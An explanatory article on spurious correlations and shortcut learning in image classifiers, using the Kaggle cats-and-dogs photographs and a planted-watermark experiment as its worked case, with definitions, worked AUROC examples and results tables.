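# Spurious correlations in image benchmarks, with the Kaggle cats-and-dogs photographs as a worked case

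## The cat and dog photographs and how a classifier learns from them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Its makers collect thousands of pictures, label each with the right answer, and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels, without giving it a description of either animal. Pictures in a collection often have properties that go with the label for reasons unrelated to the animal, such as a photographer's watermark, and the program can learn those instead. Researchers call the association between such a property and the label a spurious correlation, because it holds in the collection but may not hold where the program is used.

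Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately created a spurious correlation. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests and shared data, and placed a pale translucent logo, a Q-shaped mark with the words "QAI LABS", over most of the dog pictures and a minority of the cat pictures. Classifiers trained on these pictures did well on new pictures with the same pattern of logos, but clearly worse when the logo appeared on cats as often as on dogs, because their "dog" answers depended partly on the logo.

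### From a website's entrance test to a public corpus

The best-known cat and dog photographs come from a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) proposed it in *Asirra*. The visitor sees twelve photographs and picks out the cats. People in their studies solved it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to succeed no more than once in 54,000 attempts unless machine vision made a major advance.

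Twelve pictures looked like enough because a program that guesses at random gets all twelve right only once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts on average. The estimate of 1 in 54,000 is lower still, presumably because the paper adds two algorithms that widen the gap between people and machines. Kaggle's contest page, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs*, mentions an informal poll in which vision experts thought even 60% accuracy per picture would be hard to beat. At 60%, a program passes once in 459 attempts.

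Asirra needed a very large set of photographs already identified as cats or dogs. Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals, supplied more than three million, and in return Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each picture. According to Microsoft's *Kaggle Cats and Dogs Dataset* (2024), people at thousands of animal shelters across the United States had sorted the pictures by hand. They were advertising animals and had no reason to think about machine learning. If shelters tended to photograph cats in one way and dogs in another, the collection included that difference.

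Microsoft released about 25,000 of the photographs, a small part of the full collection, for research, and Kaggle built a contest on them in 2013. Machine Learning Mastery's *Develop a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Step-by-Step to Classify Photographs* describes the contest data as 12,500 labelled photographs of dogs, 12,500 labelled photographs of cats, and another 12,500 unlabelled photographs that contestants had to classify. The contest made the photographs a benchmark, a fixed collection that people use to compare programs by their scores.

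Lopez (2013) reported in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* that Kaggle ran the cats-and-dogs competition as a "playground" contest and offered the winner a $76 donation to an animal charity. It opened on 25 September 2013, when one attack on Asirra had already reached 82.7% accuracy. Within about two weeks the leading entry stood at 96.7% and the next at 85.7%, a gap wide enough to raise suspicions about the leader's methods. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* recorded. He used OverFeat, a neural network library he had written during his doctorate. If errors fall independently, a program with that accuracy passes a twelve-picture Asirra puzzle about 88% of the time, so the photographs could no longer reliably keep programs out.

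### A standard exercise for beginners

The photographs remained useful for teaching. Anyone can check the labels by looking, which is not true of chest X-rays or satellite images. The two classes are equal in size, so a program that guesses gets 50%, and any score above that is easy to interpret. Training is also quick. *Image classification from scratch* (fchollet, 2020), an example on the website of the Keras neural-network library, shows a run of 25 passes through the data. The last pass took 53 seconds, and at that pace the whole run would take about 22 minutes. The trained program classified about 94% of the held-back pictures correctly.

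Machine Learning Mastery recommends the set as a "hello world" exercise, a first project for beginners. In *Week 1*, an assignment from a TensorFlow course by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, students build a network for "the famous Cats vs Dogs dataset". Google's *Introducing Machine Learning Practica* reported that more than 10,000 Google employees had trained cat and dog classifiers in the company's image course. So many people have learned from this task what a good score looks like.

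### Several collections under one name, and their defects

The name "Cats vs Dogs" refers to slightly different sets of files. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a version with 23,262 pictures, after dropping 1,738 files as corrupted. The Keras example starts from the same Microsoft archive but deletes 1,590 files and keeps 23,410. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, lists TensorFlow's figure of 1,738 dropped files but Keras's count of 23,410 pictures. *Boilerplate for preparing cats and dogs dataset* (nateraw, 2021), a preparation script, uses the same rule as Keras, which explains the count. The card credits nateraw with adding the dataset.

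The rule for removing "corrupted" files discards any file that lacks the letters "JFIF", the name of a common variety of the JPEG format, in its first few bytes. A JPEG file can lack those letters and still open normally. TensorFlow's current version of the dataset also re-encodes the pictures to get rid of warnings about damaged data. This is harmless for most purposes, but anyone who studies traces of file storage needs to know which version they have, because file size in the original version is a clue to which animal is pictured, and re-encoding may change that.

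Some of the pictures themselves are also defective. In the fast.ai course forum thread *Abnormal Kaggle "Dog" picture*, participants found that the training file dog.5604.jpg contains no dog, only the words "camera shy". The person who started the thread found it by luck while looking through samples of a model's right and wrong answers, and first took it for a bug in the code. Another participant pointed to cat.4688.jpg as a second odd picture. A couple of bad files among 25,000 hardly move a score, but they show that a very popular collection can go without anyone checking every picture by eye.

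Clark and colleagues put their logo on pictures from a smaller Kaggle upload by a user called tongpython. Hugging Face's *Cat and Dog*, a copy of that upload without its duplicates, has 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures. A natural guess is that the photographs descend from Asirra, but the dataset's card gives no source beyond the Kaggle page. Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2024), in *Dogs vs. Cats*, list a smaller version with 3,000 images and give the Kaggle contest as its homepage.

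The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset is a different collection. Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs*, assembled its 7,349 pictures of 37 breeds from the pet sites Catster and Dogster, Flickr and Google image search. They discarded pictures with poor lighting, off-centre pets or pets in clothes, so the set is tidier than the shelter photographs. Courses use it under much the same name, for instance ScaDS's *Convolutional Neural Network Cats vs. Dogs Classifier*. Results on one of these collections do not necessarily carry over to another. The same is true of artefacts, which are telltale properties that come from how people gathered, stored or marked the pictures.

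### How a network gets from pixels to an answer

Most of the classifiers in this history since 2013 are convolutional neural networks, and Clark and colleagues used a simple one. Its input is 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 128 by 128 picture. The network slides small filters over the picture, each a grid of weights covering 3 by 3 pixels. At every position, it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that this part of the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 maps, each showing where one pattern occurs.

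The network then sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which roughly halves the width and height of every map. It repeats the procedure twice, applying 128 and then 256 filters to the previous layer's maps. Later filters can therefore respond to combinations of simple patterns over a larger area, perhaps an ear, a muzzle or the outline of a letter in a logo. The last layers combine these responses into one number for "cat" and one for "dog", which a standard formula converts into probabilities.

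At the start, the weights are random and the network's answers are no better than guesses. The training program shows the network a batch of labelled pictures (64 in this case) and computes a penalty for each. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The program then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch. Clark and colleagues ran it through the training pictures 100 times.

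The penalty depends only on the labels and the probabilities, so training gives more weight to any pattern of pixels that helps lower it, whether or not it is part of an animal. A logo that looks the same in every picture may well be easier to learn than an animal, which can face any direction, be half hidden or, as in one photograph that Machine Learning Mastery displays, be barely in the frame.

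### Scores: the test set, accuracy and AUROC

A network with millions of weights can partly memorise its training pictures, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it classifies new ones. Researchers therefore usually divide the collection at random before training. Clark and colleagues trained on 70% of their pictures (6,720). They used 15% (1,440) as a validation set, to choose the best version of the network during training, and kept the remaining 15% as a test set for the final score.

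The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy requires a cut-off, because the classifier produces a number, such as the probability of "dog", and somebody has to decide which values count as a dog, for example anything above 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture.

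In an invented example, a classifier gives three dogs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two cats scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.5, it misjudges the third dog and the first cat, so its accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. AUROC is the share of dog-cat pairs in which the dog has the higher score. This is true of five of the six pairs, all except the dog at 0.4 and the cat at 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Halving all five scores puts every picture below the cut-off, so the classifier labels them all "cat" and accuracy drops to 40%, but the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order has not changed.

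### Why a test set from the same collection cannot expose its artefacts

Testing a classifier on a random split of the photographs can reveal memorising but not reliance on artefacts, because artefacts appear in about the same proportions in the training and test sets. If most dog photographs in the collection contain a logo, most of those in each set will too. A classifier that relies on the logo will then score higher on both sets.

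The five pictures show how moving the logo can change the AUROC even when the classifier and the animals stay the same. Suppose the classifier adds 0.25 to the dog score whenever a picture contains the logo. If the logo is on the weakest dog, that dog's score rises from 0.4 to 0.65, above both cats, and the AUROC becomes 1. If it is on the first cat instead, that cat's score rises from 0.6 to 0.85, only four of the six pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67.

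A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later meets. A classifier's reliance on an artefact becomes visible only when the shift involves that artefact. The classifiers of Clark and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.92 on test pictures with the original pattern of logos, which gave no sign of a problem, but 0.79 when half of the cats and half of the dogs carried the logo.

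The well-known scores for the cat and dog photographs are limited as evidence because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The Keras example holds back a random fifth of the archive. TensorFlow supplies its version as a single "train" portion, so users who want a test set from it have to take one from the same pictures. Kaggle withheld the labels of its 12,500 test photographs, which stops contestants from training on the answers, but a classifier can still rely on a trait that those photographs share with the training set. Sermanet's 98.9% is strong evidence that his network could sort photographs from this source, but it does not show how much of that skill depended on the animals.

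Testing on a different collection is more informative. Parkhi and colleagues did this, though their aim was to beat Asirra. They used the Oxford pictures to train a classifier that looks for the shape of cat and dog faces. It reached 94.2% accuracy on the Oxford pictures and 92.9% on 24,990 Asirra pictures. The drop of 1.3 percentage points suggests that the classifier relied little on peculiarities of the Oxford set, but it could still have relied on a pattern common to both collections. For example, if people tend to photograph dogs outdoors and cats on the sofa, a classifier could use that difference in either collection without losing accuracy.

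## What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers disagree about whether a correlation like the one between outdoor settings and dogs is spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of the features that classifiers wrongly rely on.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and recorded the objections to spurious correlations in each. In 126 papers the objection was that they do not carry over to new data, in 104 that they are irrelevant to the task, in 80 that they do harm, and in 53 that a person would not use them. Machine learning took the term from statistics, but only 12 papers relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The counts are rough, since one paper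 could count several times and many papers state their reasons loosely, but the statistical definition is clearly rare.

### Cues, artefacts and shortcuts

A cue is any property of a picture that could help predict its label, such as an ear, a lawn, a logo or the file size. Logos and file sizes, unlike ears, are artefacts because they come from how people marked or stored the pictures. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, and it fails when the correlation changes.

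A dataset can contain an artefact that a classifier does not use. If a logo appears on cats as often as on dogs, it does not correlate with the label. Even if a logo appears mostly on dogs, a classifier may learn to recognise dogs by other means and ignore it. A trained classifier exploits an artefact only if it uses it, and nobody can establish that by looking at the pictures alone.

A spurious correlation can arise without an artefact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes "world-induced" from "sampling-induced" correlations. The correlation between ducks and water is world-induced because ducks spend more time on water than sparrows do, and it would appear even in a perfect sample of all bird photographs. If a photographer's signature appears only on the duck pictures, that correlation is sampling-induced, and a better sample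 would remove it.

### The argument from causation

The statistical definition has an obvious appeal in the case of a logo. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives a current version, in which shortcuts use features that correlate with the desired output but do not cause it. Written out, the argument against using the logo is:

1. The logo does not cause the label, because adding it to a picture of a cat does not turn the cat into a dog.
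2. If a cue does not cause the label, the association between them is spurious.
3. A classifier that uses a spurious association is making an error.
4. Therefore, a classifier that uses the logo is making an error.

A feature can fail to cause the label without being spurious. A logo in a photograph does not cause the animal to be a dog, but neither do the dog's ears, so if every feature that doesn't cause the label were spurious, every pixel of the dog would be too. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) uses handwritten digits to explain how the label can cause the pixels instead. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the movement that produces the image. Similarly, in most photographs, the animal causes the ear-shaped patch in the picture.

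One reply is that the label is the word somebody typed after looking at the picture, not the animal itself. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes this dispute for text, where a reviewer's opinion may cause the words of the review, or an annotator's reading of the words may cause the label. If the label is the annotator's word, ears cause it and logos normally do not, so logos count as spurious and ears do not, as desired. But this result depends on how the labelling was organised. Shelter staff presumably identified a dog by looking at the animal in front of them, without needing the photograph. The ears in their pictures would then be spurious, even though the same ears would not be spurious in a collection labelled from the photographs.

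A better repair to premise 2 is to count an association as spurious only if neither the feature nor the target causes the other. Clark and colleagues separate three cases: the feature causes the target (a mutation that raises the risk of a disease), the target causes the feature (a disease that deforms an organ), and something else causes both. Under the repaired premise, the correlation with logos is spurious but the correlation with ears is not. Whether premise 3 still holds depends on the common cause.

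### The photographer as a common cause

Suppose one photographer puts a logo on his pictures and mostly photographs dogs. Call the photographer C, the logo W, the label Y and the animal's ears E. The arrows run from cause to effect:

W ← C → Y → E

The photographer causes the picture's label in the sense that he decides which animal is in the picture. C is a confounder, a common cause of the cue and the label. Many papers use the word for the cue instead. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives watermarks as an example of confounders, whereas in the later paper by Clark and colleagues, which shares three of its authors, the photographer is the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving the word for the common cause, which avoids confusing removing the logo with removing the photographer.

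The graph splits the correlation into three parts that can change separately:

P(C, W, Y) = P(C) × P(W | C) × P(Y | C)

P(C) is how often the photographer occurs, P(W | C) is how often pictures are marked, given who took them, and P(Y | C) is how often each person photographs cats or dogs. In an invented collection of 1,000 pictures, the photographer took 450 of dogs and 50 of cats, and other people took 50 of dogs and 450 of cats. Only the photographer puts a logo on his pictures, and he puts it on all of them. A crude classifier labels a picture "dog" if it has the logo and "cat" otherwise.

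| What changes | Accuracy | AUROC | Dogs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.90 | 450 of 500 |
| The photographer leaves and the others take all 1,000 pictures | 90% | 0.50 | 0 of 100 |
| He photographs as many cats as dogs | 70% | 0.74 | 250 of 300 |
| He stops marking his pictures | 50% | 0.50 | 0 of 500 |

When the photographer leaves, accuracy stays the same because the classifier now labels every picture a cat, and nine in ten of the remaining pictures show cats. The failure is visible in the AUROC. If he starts photographing cats too, the logo still appears but is less informative about the animal. If he stops marking his pictures, the classifier labels his dogs as cats. A redesigned logo would cause similar errors if the classifier no longer recognised it. In all these cases dogs still have dogs' ears, because none of the changes affects the arrow from Y to E.

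Clark and colleagues report that their classifiers got worse when the photographer's prevalence or his preference for dogs changed, and they expect the same if he changes his watermark. But their test for prevalence can also be read another way, because it used the same test animals without the logo. That is closer to a photographer who stops watermarking his photos than to one who leaves. If he left and everyone else kept their habits, the share of dogs would also fall, as it does in the table.

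### Confounders that do no harm

The repaired argument still depends on premise 3, that using a confounded association is an error. Bell and Wang give a simple counterexample. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not move the sea, but a model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well, and the association will last because the moon's cycle is stable.

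Clark and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case with the same structure. A genetic disposition causes symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, and it also causes abnormalities that show up on a scan. The abnormalities need not cause the symptoms. If genetic sequencing is too expensive, doctors may want a program that predicts the diagnosis from the scan. Because both links are biological, the program may well work in other groups of patients. Clark and colleagues are right that people often set up machine-learning problems to rely on confounded associations.

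A well-known failure has the same graph. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff place in the picture, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. The hospital causes both the look of the scan and the share of sick patients, just as the genetic disposition causes both the abnormality and the symptoms. The program failed because those links differ from one hospital to the next. Distinguishing the useful marker from the useless one requires knowing how stable the links are, which the arrows don't show.

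There is also some evidence that excluding non-causal inputs lowers accuracy. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) restricts a prediction model to variables that directly cause the patient's outcome, and proves that such a model withstands interventions on other variables. The model did even better when it was given all the variables. This is one system in one field, but the result is evidence against the idea that non-causal information is worthless.

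A classifier can also fail when it relies on a causal link. Steinmann and colleagues consider a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, with no confounder. A model can predict C from A, but the prediction fails when something outside the chain sets C.

The argument from causation holds only as a rule of thumb, but it is a good one. Eisenstein defends it with sparse mechanism shift, the principle that a complex system consists of fairly independent parts and that a move to a new setting usually changes only a few of them. In restaurant reviews, "pizza" may go with praise because these reviewers like pizza, while "amazing" goes with praise because of what it means. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A logo is like "pizza" because its link to dogs depends on one man's habits, which can change suddenly, whereas the link between ears and dogs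 depends on biology.

### Stability between training and use

If instability is what does the damage, it makes sense to put it into the definition directly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) does so by splitting a picture into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s. For a given label y, the core part has the same distribution in training and in testing, and the spurious part does not:

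p_train(x_c | y) = p_test(x_c | y), but p_train(x_s | y) ≠ p_test(x_s | y)

In the invented collection, the logo is on 90% of the dog pictures at first. That share falls to zero if the photographer leaves or stops adding the logo, and to 83% if he starts photographing cats. The share of dogs with ears does not change. One weakness of the formula is that it ignores the size of the change. A drop from 90% to 89% would make the logo spurious, though no user would notice the effect.

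Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a stricter condition. The spurious feature must add information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but add none in use. This fits the case where the photographer leaves, but fits less well if the logo moves from dogs to cats. The logo then still adds information when the animal is hard to make out, but it now indicates a cat instead of a dog, which misleads the classifier and is worse than adding no information.

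One study predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. The algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale without changing the order does not affect them. A prediction model that used all available features explained 85% of the variation on the original problems but 23% on the stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching cannot affect explained 45% on both. The first model's drop must come from a shortcut because mathematics guarantees that the scale should not matter, but no such guarantee is known for photographs of dogs.

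The serious objection to defining spuriousness by stability is that it leaves open where the correlation has to hold. Bell and Wang point out that no rule works on every conceivable set of data, so requiring complete stability would make all correlations spurious. Researchers often ask for stability under "natural" or "real-world" changes, but a correlation may hold in the next city and fail on the next continent. They can resolve this by naming the intended use. "Grass is a spurious cue for dogs" is incomplete until somebody adds "for pictures taken in flats" or "for pictures from other shelters". This makes the word less convenient, but it lets people test a prediction instead of arguing about definitions.

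The training data alone cannot show whether a correlation is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and they are right, because if every dog picture had the logo and no cat picture did, the logo would predict the label without error in that collection. A proposal by Gardner and colleagues, which Eisenstein examines, is too broad. For language tasks, they regard any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, because context can reverse what a word means. Applied to pictures, this would again count the ears as spurious. Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject.

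### The designer's intention and the human standard

Steinmann and colleagues prefer to define spuriousness by the task. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that the task's designer does not consider relevant. Water is spurious when the task is to identify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to identify them by habitat, water is relevant and the beak is spurious.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A person would have used shape, but position and the number of white pixels also separated the training pictures, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended answer. Geirhos and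 colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Whether something in a picture counts as irrelevant depends on the available labels. Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 possible labels, in which a person proudly holds up a fish, a tench. ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant, though the photographer probably saw the person as relevant.

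If a shelter's software stamps a logo on every dog picture and always will, the definitions by intention and by stability give different answers about whether the correlation is spurious. The logo is completely reliable for sorting that shelter's files, but it doesn't help someone who wants a program that recognises dogs. Both judgements are reasonable because they concern different uses. Stability gives the right answer for each use once that use is specified, but the designer's intention is still needed to determine which uses matter.

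Human behaviour is a less helpful standard. It correctly rules out file size, which nobody can see in a photograph, but it would also rule out a faint sign of disease that no radiologist has noticed. Geirhos and colleagues grant that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. People also use context, and recognise objects faster where they expect them, though they depend on it much less than networks do. Bell and Wang add that some findings about visual perception vary substantially between societies, so it is unclear which people would set the standard.

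Harm is best treated separately from spuriousness. Most nurses are women, and that correlation is stable in many countries, but an image generator that depicts every nurse as a woman may still deserve criticism. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog because of a logo is relying on a spurious correlation, even though the mistake hardly hurts anyone.

### Leaks, wrong labels, novelties and suppressors

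Data leakage means that the training or test data contain information about the answer that the classifier will not have in use. The Kaggle training files have names such as dog.5604.jpg, so a program that read the names would be right every time without learning anything about dogs. Leakage can also happen without an artefact. If copies of the same photograph are in both the training and the test set, the classifier can score well by memorising it. The size of the Kaggle files is an artefact that also leaks the label.

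A label error is a mistake in the label, not the cue. A single error, such as the "dog" file that shows no dog, creates no pattern that a classifier could use on other pictures, but systematic errors can. If annotators kept mistaking small fluffy dogs for cats, fluffiness would correlate with the label "cat", and the classifier would learn the annotators' mistake.

A novel feature is absent from the training images and appears only when the classifier is in use. A classifier that has never seen a logo cannot have learned to associate logos with dogs. It may still give worse answers when a logo appears, for instance because the logo covers part of the animal's face, but this weakness is not a shortcut.

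A suppressor is a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself but helps cancel noise in another feature. It is harder to recognise because a good classifier ought to use it. Wilming and colleagues work through the arithmetic, which can be illustrated with a lamp that throws glare on some photographs. Let the signal be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The classifier measures x1 (the signal plus the glare) on the animal and x2 (the glare alone) in a corner of the picture.

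| Picture | x1 = signal + glare | x2 = glare | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog without glare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with glare | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat without glare | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat with glare | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Using x1 alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the cat in the glare scores higher than the dog without it. Using x2 alone gives 0.5, because each level of glare occurs once with a dog and once with a cat. The difference x1 − x2 separates the animals perfectly. Clark and colleagues suggest that a translucent logo could have the same effect as the glare. If it covers cats and dogs equally often, a classifier might use the visible part of the logo to subtract it from the animal underneath. An attribution map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to an answer, may therefore highlight a logo that the classifier only subtracts.

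A model that uses a suppressor can still fail when the glare changes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general formula, in which the weight on x2 depends on how strongly the glare reaches each of the two places. If a new camera angle halves the glare in the corner, x1 − x2 for the cat in the glare becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a cut-off at zero classifies the cat as a dog. If the glare disappears, the classification is still correct, because x2 is 0 and x1 is the signal alone.

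The case without glare is a problem for the condition that Tanaka and colleagues use. Once x1 is known, x2 adds information about the label in training but not in use, so x2 would count as spurious and the classifier as an example of shortcut learning, although it makes no mistakes. A definition based only on where the information is, and not on whether the rule fails, cannot distinguish the two cases.

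### Cages, collars, grass and coat colour

If shelters photographed cats in cages and dogs on the lawn, cage bars would correlate with the label "cat" only because of how the pictures were taken. The correlation would still hold for a shelter that kept this routine and wanted to sort next month's pictures. It would be spurious for a phone app, because few owners photograph their cats behind bars, and the app could label a dog in a travel crate as a cat.

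Dogs probably wear collars more often than cats do in everyday life, so the correlation does not come only from how the photographs were collected. The direction of causation does not make it spurious either, because an owner buys a collar because the animal is a dog, which makes the collar an effect of the label, like the ears. But the custom of putting collars on pets varies. A collar is fair supporting evidence for family pets in a country where most dogs and few cats wear collars, but it is spurious for strays or in places where cats wear collars with bells.

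Grass behind dogs has the same structure, since people take dogs for walks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests suspected features by searching for real photographs that contain the feature without the object, which here would mean photographs of empty lawns. A classifier that uses grass to decide an ambiguous case may be reasonable in a park, but one that labels an empty lawn as a dog is relying on a shortcut by any definition.

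Coat colour belongs to the animal, so it is not an artefact, and people use it too, but it can still mislead. If a collection happened to contain many black cats and few black dogs, "black means cat" would be a spurious correlation even though the cue is the animal's own fur. For text, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features on which the label does depend, though not on them alone. The word "not" is of the second kind, because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A breed's typical coat is similar. It is good evidence for the breed, but Labradors can be black, yellow or brown. A network may treat such a property as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard networks classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. The remedy is to make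 such a classifier weigh colour and texture together with shape, since hiding colour and texture would discard real evidence about the animal.

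## Planting a watermark in the cat and dog photographs

In ordinary photographs, a cue such as coat colour varies along with breed, lighting and background, and nobody knows exactly how often it appears with each label. A planted-cue experiment avoids both problems by adding a cue to real pictures at a chosen rate in each class, then training classifiers on the result. Clark and colleagues did this by putting a logo on cat and dog photographs. They were mainly studying attribution maps, but they first had to establish that their classifiers used the logo.

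### Three versions of the same photographs

They started with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the logo. In the balanced version, half of each do, and in the third, none do. Within each class, they chose at random which pictures got the logo, so it has no connection with breed, lighting or anything else in the photograph.

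The logo covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the picture, near the top. If x is the original brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and w is the value of the logo at that point, the new brightness is

1 − w(1 − x)

Inside the logo, w lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Where w is 0.2, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.8, a mid-grey one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a white one stays at 1. The logo therefore stands out on dark fur and almost disappears against a white wall. An ear under the logo keeps 20% to 40% of its original contrast, so it remains faintly visible.

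A single network would be weak evidence, because its score depends partly on which photographs are in the training set and on the random starting weights. Clark and colleagues divided the collection in five different ways and trained five networks on each division, so every score is an average over 25 networks. Within a division, all three versions use the same animals for training and the same animals for testing, so a difference between two scores cannot come from one test set having easier animals, and no network is tested on a photograph it was trained on.

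The validation pictures had the same pattern of logos as the training pictures, so in the confounded version, selecting the best network would tend to favour networks that used the logo. The same thing happens in ordinary practice, where people also choose a model using data from the collection they trained it on.

### What the networks scored

Clark and colleagues tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance.

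| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Balanced | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| No logos | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures have the best score in the table when the logo is distributed as it was in training, but their score falls by 13 points when the logo appears equally often on cats and dogs.

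The networks trained on balanced pictures score about the same in every test. They are the fairest comparison for the confounded networks in the first row, because their training pictures also included the logo and differed only in that the logo did not predict the animal. Compared with them, the confounded networks score 3.6 points higher where the pattern holds and 9.6 points lower where it does not.

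The networks in the last row also do worse when the logo appears, although they never saw it in training and so cannot be using it as a shortcut. They probably never learned to classify pictures partly covered by a bright shape, whereas the balanced networks did and lost only half a point on plain photographs. The networks trained without the logo lose more accuracy on the confounded test than on the balanced one. Since most of the logos in the confounded test are on dogs, this might mean that the logo makes these networks slightly more likely to classify a picture as a cat. Clark and colleagues did not test this.

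Only the confounded networks do well when the logo follows the label and badly when it doesn't. This pattern is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than a fall in the score when a logo appears, which is not enough for a diagnosis.

The result did not depend on where the logo was, as one would expect of a convolutional network. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the logo in a random place in each picture, and the confounded networks scored 91.8, 79.3 and 86.9 on the same three tests. Reversing the brightness scale, so that 1 stood for black, also made little difference (92.2, 78.2 and 85.9).

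The confounded networks do badly on some pictures, which the averages don't show. The cat-dog pairs used to compute the AUROC fall into four groups according to which animal carries the logo. The last column below is an estimate from the published scores; Clark and colleagues do not report it.

| Who carries the logo | Share of pairs, confounded test | Share of pairs, balanced test | Pairs ranked correctly (estimate) |
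|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dog | 64% | 25% | 98% |
| Both | 16% | 25% | 86% |
| Neither | 16% | 25% | 86% |
| Only the cat | 4% | 25% | 45% |

In the test without logos, the networks rank 86% of pairs correctly. If they do equally well when both animals have a logo, the other two test scores determine their accuracy on each of the two remaining groups. When only the cat has the logo, the networks rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Because such pairs make up only 4% of the confounded test, its score looks good despite these errors.

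### Why the logo is worth using

Using the logo as evidence is correct reasoning, given the training pictures. Suppose an animal is half hidden behind a sofa, and the visible half makes it 30% likely to be a dog. The odds of "dog" are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. In the confounded collection, the logo is four times as common on dogs as on cats. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a logo on the picture multiplies the odds by four, to 1.71, which raises the probability to 63%. If the picture has no logo, the original odds are divided by four, to 0.11, and the probability drops to about 10%.

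With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

ln(odds with the logo) = ln(odds from the animal) + ln(0.8/0.2) = ln(odds from the animal) + 1.386

This suits a neural network because the difference between its final numbers for "dog" and "cat" is the logarithm of the odds. To use the logo perfectly, a network only has to add 1.386 to that difference when the logo is there and subtract 1.386 when it isn't. The same constant is right for every picture because Clark and colleagues placed the logos at random within each class.

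Training rewards a network for combining the logo with the animal's appearance. On pictures where the animal alone looks 30% likely to be a dog, a network that ignores the logo can get its average penalty no lower than 0.61, while one that uses Bayes' rule can reach 0.45. The logo matters much less for clear pictures. If the animal is 99% certain to be a dog, a missing logo lowers the probability only to 96%. With a cut-off at 50%, the logo determines the answer only when the animal alone gives a probability between 20% and 80%.

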